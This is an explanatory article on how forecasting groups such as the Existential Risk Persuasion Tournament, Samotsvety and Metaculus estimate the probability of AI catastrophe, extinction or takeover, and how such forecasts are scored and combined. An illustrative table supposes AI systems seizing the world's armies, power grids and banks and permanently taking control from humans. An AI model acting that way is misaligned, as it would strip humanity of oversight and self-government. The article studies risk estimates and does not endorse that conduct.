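# Forecasting groups' published estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction risk

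## The question and the groups that forecast it

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are numerical probabilities that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, cause human extinction or take control of the world from humans. Two researchers at Oxford collected an early set in 2008. Several organisations have since asked AI researchers, specialists in other global risks, the general public and people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments for their estimates. These organisations have also tried to reward, score and combine the answers, which is difficult when the event is decades away and, in the case of extinction, would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

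The published estimates vary widely, partly because forecasters disagree about AI. The studies have also asked about different events, over different periods, with different rules on what AI must have caused, so two figures both called "AI risk" can be estimates of quite different things.

### What the probability refers to

Some risks can be estimated by counting past events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million, based on past deaths. There are no past AI extinctions to count, so a probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how likely the forecaster thinks the event is, given the evidence so far. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt whether one-off events have probabilities at all, but they argue for using numbers anyway,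 partly because words convey likelihood less clearly. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success, and they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote their report later explained that they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly understood the phrase as more hopeful than that.

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe must specify an outcome, a deadline and a rule about which causes count. The deadline is usually 2100. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also forecast for 2030 and 2050, and participants in a later study forecast up to a thousand years ahead.

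It is harder to define when AI has caused a catastrophe. On Metaculus, an open forecasting website, one question is whether a global catastrophe, if it happens, will come from an AI failure. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the test: the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". This test is easy enough to apply to a rogue system, but much harder to apply to a war in which software picks the targets or a pandemic that terrorists started with a chatbot's help. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the risk from AI over the next ten years, one member noted that the number assumed AI-powered wars would count, alongside misuse and takeover. A colleague who shared all of that member's views but excluded such wars could give a lower estimate.

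Some questions are also conditional. An earlier Samotsvety forecast gave the probability of AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe struck before sufficiently advanced AI existed. Excluding scenarios in which one did makes the probability somewhat higher than it would be without the condition.

The groups differ most in the outcomes they forecast. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, described its two main outcomes in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). They were extinction and the death of a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Institute later brought together people who worry about AI and people who do not, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* deals with extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

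The table applies each definition to one hypothetical case. In 2070, a network of AI systems seizes the world's armies, power grids and banks. The fighting kills 2% of humanity. The survivors have food, housing and a working economy, but no human institution ever regains control.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Who has asked about it | Does the invented case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years | XPT; Metaculus, with a 10% fall in population instead of deaths | No. Only 2% die |
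| AI extinction | AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | XPT | No |
| 95% fall in population | An AI catastrophe goes on to cut the population by at least 95% | Metaculus | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out or loses its prospects for good; the exact wording varies by study | Forecasting Research Institute, as extinction or collapse of civilisation | Yes, if permanent loss of control is enough. No, if civilisation must collapse |
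| AI takeover | AI systems gain control over humanity against human wishes, whether or not most people die | Samotsvety | Yes |

If the fighting killed 15% instead of 2%, the case would also count as an AI catastrophe. If an AI-designed virus killed 15% of humanity in a year and the survivors then rebuilt, the case would count only under the first row. So a forecaster can consistently give takeover a higher or lower probability than catastrophe. But barring a very slow decline, a forecaster must give the 10% threshold at least as high a probability as extinction.

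The thresholds are also further apart than they look. A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people alive, some 80,000 times as many as the XPT's limit for extinction. Even the two versions of the 10% threshold do not quite match, because births offset deaths: a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity over five years could leave the population down by less than a tenth. (This matters only near the line, and most scenarios that people worry about lie well to one side of it.)

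The Institute's adversarial collaboration used a still broader outcome. It covers extinction as well as cases where misuse or misalignment of AI (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) halves the human population and greatly lowers human wellbeing. Karger described this to Rodriguez and Harris as a "cluster of bad outcomes". Readers can infer little about extinction from a probability for the cluster unless the forecaster also gives extinction's share of it.

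### Where superforecasters come from

Many of these studies give special weight to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about a year. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored four yearly tournaments in which five university teams competed to find the best way to draw forecasts from crowds. The roughly 500 questions were of the kind quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021), such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014. IARPA dropped teams that missed its accuracy benchmarks, and after two years only Good Judgment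 remained.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project recruited between 2,200 and 3,900 volunteer forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and took a battery of psychological and political knowledge tests. Most were American men, with an average age of about 40. At the end of each year the project ranked everyone by Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities people gave and what happened, so lower is better. The top 2% (60 people after the first year) became superforecasters, and the project put them in teams together for the following year.

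Some of the top 2% in any ranking of thousands of people will be there by luck. But the project's own paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the leaders did not drift back towards the average in either of two consecutive years, as they would have if their success had been mostly luck. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, found that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. On the second year's questions, the best superforecaster scored 0.14, where lower is better, and giving even odds to every possibility would have scored 0.53.

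Superforecasters' skill is real, but the questions that tested it mostly looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. Over the four years, superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters were at 100. There is little evidence about longer ranges. Kokotajlo reads the evidence as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. The Institute's own *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* likewise credits superforecasters with a record only over "short time horizons".

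The size of the probabilities is a less obvious gap. IARPA picked questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate. That is good evidence that superforecasters can tell 60% from 70%, but hardly any evidence that they can tell 0.1% from 1%, which is often the distinction that matters for extinction. Karger concedes that this problem applies to everyone, including experts: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

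Kokotajlo still thinks superforecasters' record is some evidence of their skill in other fields. The habits associated with accuracy, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and revising often, seem to him to be general truth-finding skills rather than tricks for predicting elections. People who did well on one sort of geopolitical question also tended to do well on others, and the questions varied widely. That is a fair reason to prefer a superforecaster's long-range guess to a stranger's. It is a weaker reason to prefer it to an AI researcher's, because the professionals whom superforecasters beat in those years were intelligence analysts forecasting world affairs. The Association for Psychological Science puts the margin at almost 30%.

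### The organisations

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose launch announcement listed a core team of six, including Karger. According to *About FRI*, the Institute's work includes running panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, biological weapons and nuclear war, and devising ways to reward honest forecasts of the distant future. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has funded both the Institute and Tetlock's earlier research.

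Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes Good Judgment Inc as a company spun off from the IARPA project to serve public and private clients. The company holds the trademark on the word "superforecaster" and sells subscriptions, custom forecasts and training. Its profile in an online directory, Village's *GJ LLC*, lists Warren Hatch as chief executive, with Tetlock and Mellers as co-founders and advisers.

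Samotsvety is a much smaller group of forecasters who publish together. Each member who answers a question gives a probability, often with a comment, and the group publishes the individual numbers, their range, and a combined figure. Thirteen members answered the question on AI takeover, and six gave numbers for the 2024 forecast on AI. With so few people, the result can change when one member joins or sits out.

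Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a site that the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched in 2015. Deger Turan now runs it as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. Forecasters earn or lose points and occasionally win cash prizes, and Metaculus combines their answers into a community prediction. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in 2022 and later recommended a further $3 million, under its programme on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy has therefore funded two of the main sources of these forecasts, and it also pays for work to reduce the risks in question. This shared funding is relevant when comparing the forecasts, though it does not make them wrong.

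AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, studies how AI may develop and what effects it may have. It relies on grants and donations. Its best-known forecasts come from surveys of machine-learning researchers, who answer as experts and receive no reward for accuracy.

### From a conference survey to standing panels

The Oxford figures came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference of 17–20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. For deaths from superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for human extinction. The equal medians for a billion deaths and extinction suggest that respondents mostly expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone,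 though medians from separate questions cannot show what any one person thought.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They had left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero, which would make the published figures too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are also likely to take such risks more seriously than most. And there was no reward for careful answers and no later check. The later efforts differ from this one mainly in what they tried to do about those weaknesses:

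- 2016: AI Impacts begins its surveys of machine-learning researchers.
- October 2018: on Metaculus, Tamay (2018) opens a question on whether the human population will fall by 10% or more within five years. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) adds AI as a possible cause two days later, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) extends the chain in January to a 95% fall.
- June to October 2022: 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of a subject) take part in the XPT. Samotsvety publishes its forecasts of AI takeover in the same year.
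- March and August 2024: the Institute publishes its adversarial collaboration, then a study of which nearer-term questions would be most informative about AI risk. Both dates appear on EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page.
- October 2024: Samotsvety publishes forecasts of events that might precede an existential catastrophe.
- 2025: with 38 of the XPT's short-range questions now resolved, the Institute checks the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It also starts the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the US public at regular intervals.

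## Scoring and combining forecasts that cannot be checked for decades

The Good Judgment Project could rank its volunteers because its questions resolved within about a year, after which a formula scored each person's probabilities. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 this way. Researchers therefore need another way to motivate careful answers and a method for combining answers that can differ by a factor of thousands, and the published figure depends on both choices.

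### Proper scoring rules

Tournament organisers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating their true probability. The most common is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (The Good Judgment Project added up the squared errors over every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question but changes nothing else.)

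To see why this is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so they should report the probability they believe.

The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score again peaks at p = q. The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extreme mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

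Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If organisers penalised forecasters by the distance between p and o, without squaring it, someone who believed the probability was 3% would expect a penalty of 0.03 + 0.94p, and would minimise it by reporting zero.

### Why the usual rules fail for extinction

Both proofs assume that the organisers will see the outcome and pay whichever way it goes. For a question about 2100, payment comes too late to motivate anyone. A 40-year-old who forecast in 2022 would be 118 by then. Even someone certain of collecting $100 in 2100 would value it at only about $2 today, at a discount rate of 5% a year. Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes when feedback takes that long. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, counted slow feedback among the reasons ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly. The usual scoring rules do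 work for nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions.

Extinction also breaks the proof itself, because nobody collects if it happens. A forecaster who cares about the prize can ignore that case and look only at the one where humanity survives. There the Brier score is p², which is best at p = 0, and the logarithmic score is ln(1 − p), which is also best at p = 0. So a rule that is proper for elections rewards everyone for answering zero, whatever they believe. (The problem is much milder for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, since the survivors could settle the bets.)

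Even if the organisers could pay everyone, a single outcome barely separates one small probability from another. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being the better forecast. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this one, all ending without the event. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts, although the evidence would favour the experts by 0.03/0.0038, or about 8 to 1.

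The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to report honestly. Someone who believes 3% and states 0.38% worsens their expected Brier score by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Saying 60% when they believe 70% would worsen it by 0.01, about fifteen times as much. The logarithmic score looks better here because it penalises being wrong by a large factor. Under it, the same understatement worsens the expected score by 0.036, compared with 0.022 for saying 60% instead of 70%. But the penalty applies only if extinction happens. If humanity survives, stating 0.38% scores slightly better than stating 3%.

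Karger explained the evidence problem to Rodriguez and Harris using events with a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, so a handful of questions could not show whether a forecaster who said 1% was more accurate than one who said one in a million. Thousands of questions would soon show that 1% was too high, but there is only one question about AI extinction by 2100.

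### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other. A well-known precedent is John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest of 1936, in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers will choose. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for questions that will not resolve in time, or at all.

The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Both teams get the same question, which forecasters can discuss within their own team, but each forecaster submits a prediction of the other team's median. When the tournament closes, the organisers calculate the medians. The smaller the squared difference between a forecaster's prediction and the other team's median, the more they pay that forecaster. If the other team's median for AI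 extinction is 1%, a forecaster who predicted 2% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who predicted 5% has a squared error of 0.0016, which is sixteen times as large.

This method solves the timing problem, and forecasters can collect their reward no matter what they predict. It works less well for small probabilities, at least if the organisers measure distance in plain probabilities, as in this example. Against that median of 1%, an answer of 0.1% has a smaller squared error than an answer of 2%, even though 0.1% is off by a factor of ten and 2% by only a factor of two.

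Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why people might tell the truth under this rule using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they have to match each other without talking. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. But people could also settle on a different answer, as Karger and colleagues show with an example in which three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. All three saying zero is then an equilibrium, as is all three saying 100 million, meaning that none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

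Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person in the group does. They also assume that the prize is big enough to be worth the effort, and that everyone believes anyone who studies the question carefully will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, and the same holds for a million forecasters.

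I would expect the last of those assumptions to cause the most trouble for AI risk.

Careful people who have studied the question for years still give very different answers, so Bob cannot assume that he will reach Anna's number by working hard.

A more formal model in the same paper shows what the prize does. Call the true answer θ. Each forecaster spends some effort e, at a cost C(e), and gets an estimate θᵢ that is right on average and more precise the more effort they spend (its variance is 1/e). They then submit a forecast f, and their payoff is

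U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, π is the size of the prize for being close to it, and α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake. The best forecast is a weighted average of two guesses, one about the truth and one about what the others will say:

f = (α E[θ | θᵢ] + π E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

If the others honestly submit their own estimates, their average will be close to θ. The forecaster's best guess at both θ and that average is then θᵢ, so they should submit θᵢ too. A larger prize also justifies more effort.

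α must be above zero to rule out a shared bias. Suppose everyone else adds the same amount to their honest estimate. If α is zero, a forecaster cares only about the prize for agreement and does best by adding that amount too, so the bias can persist. If α is above zero, each forecaster also cares about the truth and wants to add a little less than the others do, so only honest reporting is stable. The model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Forecasters who have all read the same misleading book can agree closely and all be wrong.

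Karger and colleagues discuss several ways people might depart from honest answers. A forecaster might ignore a useful article because the other team is unlikely to have seen it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputation, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, and giving prizes for good written reasons. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep team membership anonymous or score people against several teams.

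### Experiments on reciprocal scoring

The first experiment asked whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate than ordinary scoring does. In June 2021, 1,479 people recruited through the survey site Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index and the temperature in Sydney. After removing people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 left. They had randomly assigned these people to three groups:

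- The 423 people in the Brier group knew that the five most accurate would each win $100.
- The 428 in the reciprocal group could win the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters.
- The 433 in the control group entered a lottery for the $100 prizes, so accuracy made no difference to their chances.

Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions, under ordinary accuracy scoring. The main measure was each person's squared error, rescaled so that the control group's average was zero and lower scores were better. The median was −0.34 in the control group, −0.53 in the Brier group and −0.52 in the reciprocal group. The Brier and reciprocal groups both beat the control group, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The superforecasters did much better, at −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the Brier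 group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

This is decent evidence that a prize for matching good forecasters can work about as well as a prize for predicting actual outcomes. But the superforecasters on the panel had a prize for predicting the real oil price and temperature, so the people trying to match them had a target tied to the facts. Two teams predicting each other's views on extinction don't have such a target. The questions were also about outcomes less than four weeks away, and none concerned a rare event.

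The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from Covid, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of eleven policies and two policy bundles. They had to assume that the government would introduce each policy immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster might expect a mask mandate only in a bad pandemic and so predict more deaths with the mandate than without it, even if they thought masks saved lives. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days and then talked within their teams. Their bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

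The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Both thought that combining a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the ranking suggested.

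The teams did worse on the total number of deaths, which Karger and colleagues could check. These forecasts show that two independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree and still be badly wrong. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave deaths only a 5% chance of exceeding 300,000. The United States had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of that September.

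The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it may reward forecasters for knowing what their own group thinks. A forecaster who believes their colleagues underestimate the risk from AI should submit their colleagues' lower estimate if they want the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that this strategy stops working if the other team has a strong record, because there is then no reason to expect it to be biased. They also surveyed the Covid forecasters. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four thought the other group might be biased.

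A 15% distortion is small compared with the tenfold gap between superforecasters and experts on AI extinction. But the reply depends on the other team having a record that forecasters trust, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100. If one school of thought makes up most of both teams, its members can score well by predicting people like themselves. This matters for the XPT, where people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

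### Combining many forecasts into one

Once the forecasts are in, someone has to combine them. The median is the middle answer when all of them stand in order. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by their number. For the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasters, and convert the result G back to a probability:

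G = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is G/(1 + G)

The same set of forecasts can yield very different headline figures depending on how they are combined. Suppose five people give 0.01%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 60%. The median is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is 71.51/5, or about 14.3%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are roughly 0.0001, 0.00503, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its fifth root is about 0.0153, which converts to a probability of about 1.5%.

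The table changes one answer at a time, with the other four left as they were.

| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 1% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| 1% becomes 5% | 5% | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 1% | 0% | 14.3% |

A few extreme answers can't move the median much, which is why Karger and colleagues used it in reciprocal scoring. But in a small group it depends heavily on the one or two forecasts in the middle, and in a group of any size it ignores how high the highest estimates are. Median risks for separate causes also don't always sum to the median total risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 6%, all from AI, another puts it at 6%, all from pandemics, and a third puts it at zero. The median is zero for each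 cause but 6% for the total.

Arithmetic means do add up. In that example, they are 2%, 2% and 4%. If you think that one of the five forecasters is right but have no idea which, the arithmetic mean is also your probability. It matters for decisions that depend on expected deaths, since a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 60% ought to worry people a lot. But a single high forecast can dominate the mean. The 60% forecast contributes 12 of the 14.3 percentage points, so the mean couldn't fall below 12% even if the other four forecasters all said zero.

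The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose the five forecasters learn something that multiplies everyone's odds by ten. The geometric mean gives about 13% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives about 32% if they update first and about 63% if they combine first. A defender of the arithmetic mean could reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each forecaster gets, since some of them expected it more than others. The right change in weights removes the discrepancy.

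The geometric mean works least well for probabilities near zero. A single answer of zero makes the whole group's figure zero, so analysts have to drop or replace zeros, and the choice can change the result. One person answering one in a million instead of one in ten thousand can cut the group's figure by more than half. That sensitivity is reasonable if people can tell those two probabilities apart, but much less so if they just mean "very unlikely".

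When Rodriguez and Harris asked Karger whether ratios or differences in percentage points matter more, he said it depends on how people use the forecasts. If someone multiplies the risk by the damage a disaster would do, a forecast of 3% makes the expected damage ten times as large as a forecast of 0.3%. If a government wants to keep the risk below 5%, the number of percentage points between a forecast and 5% is what matters. No single average suits every use, so it helps when studies publish the individual forecasts.

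### How wording changes small probabilities

The best evidence that people struggle with very small probabilities comes from a public survey that accompanied the XPT. The Institute recruited 912 college graduates on Prolific and asked them about the same risks as the tournament's participants. Their median probability by 2100 was 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

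In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. It first showed them ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100, which was 750,000 times lower than in the earlier survey. For extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million, which was 600,000 times lower.

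Nobody can hold both views at once, so at least one set of answers, and perhaps both, is a poor guide to what these people believed. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% simply because those are small percentages. The second version pushes people toward lower answers by showing them several tiny probabilities just before they respond. Because the Institute changed the examples and the response format together, we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to four groups, answering in percentages or as 1-in-X, with or without the examples.

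The Institute later removed the lowest probabilities from its list of examples, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then just picked the lowest one that remained. He thought they might be very bad at judging such risks, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answers express "very low" more than a specific probability, and averaging them to several decimal places makes little sense.

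People who know a subject well can have the same trouble. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

Examples can also make people more accurate. In the same conversation, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, and there are records of deaths from stings, but it shows how researchers can test different ways of asking about small probabilities. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people in a larger experiment,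 led by Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some methods give more accurate answers than others.

As of that September 2024 interview, the Institute had not repeated the wording experiment with superforecasters or experts. The effect is probably smaller for them, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament began. But even if a change of wording moved superforecasters a thousand times less than it moved the public on AI extinction, it would still divide their estimate by 600, from 0.38% to about 1 in 160,000.

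## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The XPT produced the first public forecasts of human extinction caused by AI from superforecasters competing for prizes. It also covered nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. The organisers wanted to collect probabilities and to learn whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

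### Who took part

In spring 2022 Tetlock's research team advertised for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The team also approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on these risks. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently judged their expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

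The team chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. (One of the Institute's own summaries has these totals the wrong way round, but the breakdown by field in the full report adds up to 80 experts.)

The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Among the superforecasters, 9% had. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. As with the 2008 conference survey, people who already worried about these risks were probably more likely to take part. One commenter on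 the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who joined were also unusually open to strange ideas, and pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

The Institute acknowledges that the volunteers do not represent experts in general. That doesn't mean the experts were wrong, since someone might study AI, become worried by what they learn, and only then start going to effective altruism meetups. The experts also didn't simply repeat the movement's best-known numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* is widely read among effective altruists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, even though extinction is the narrower outcome. It is safest to read the expert medians as the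 views of people who had chosen to work on these risks. A random sample of AI researchers might well have given lower numbers.

### Stages, teams and prizes

Participants answered 59 questions, with horizons ranging from under three years to several decades. (The Forecasting Research Institute later counted 172, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates or outcomes.) In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, the organisers put participants into teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and in the third they combined superforecasters and experts in mixed teams. In the fourth, each team could also see another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their numbers until 31 October.

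Each team wrote a rationale for its questions, setting out its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. The organisers offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used a slightly different form of reciprocal scoring from the 2020 Covid experiment, in which participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

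This version removed the incentive to submit colleagues' estimates as one's own, because a forecaster could state a high probability, predict that everyone else would state a low one, and still collect the reward. But the reward depended on the predictions about other people, not directly on the long-range forecasts that later readers quote. For those forecasts, the organisers relied on participants' honesty, interest in the subject and the prizes for good arguments.

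### The long-range forecasts

The table gives each group's median probability that AI will have caused a catastrophe or extinction by each date. "Experts" refers to the AI experts.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
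| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. For risk by 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200. The 2030 ratios are less informative than they look because people handle tiny probabilities poorly. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' is one in a million.

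Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how often the group expected an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. For 2100, the ratio is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For 2050, the ratios are about 4% and 22%. Superforecasters seem to have thought that AI might do great harm by mid-century but would need much longer before it could kill nearly everyone.

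For all causes combined, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%, but thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. These views are compatible because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity within weeks but would be unlikely to kill everyone in the southern hemisphere, while a hostile AI might go on to kill the survivors.

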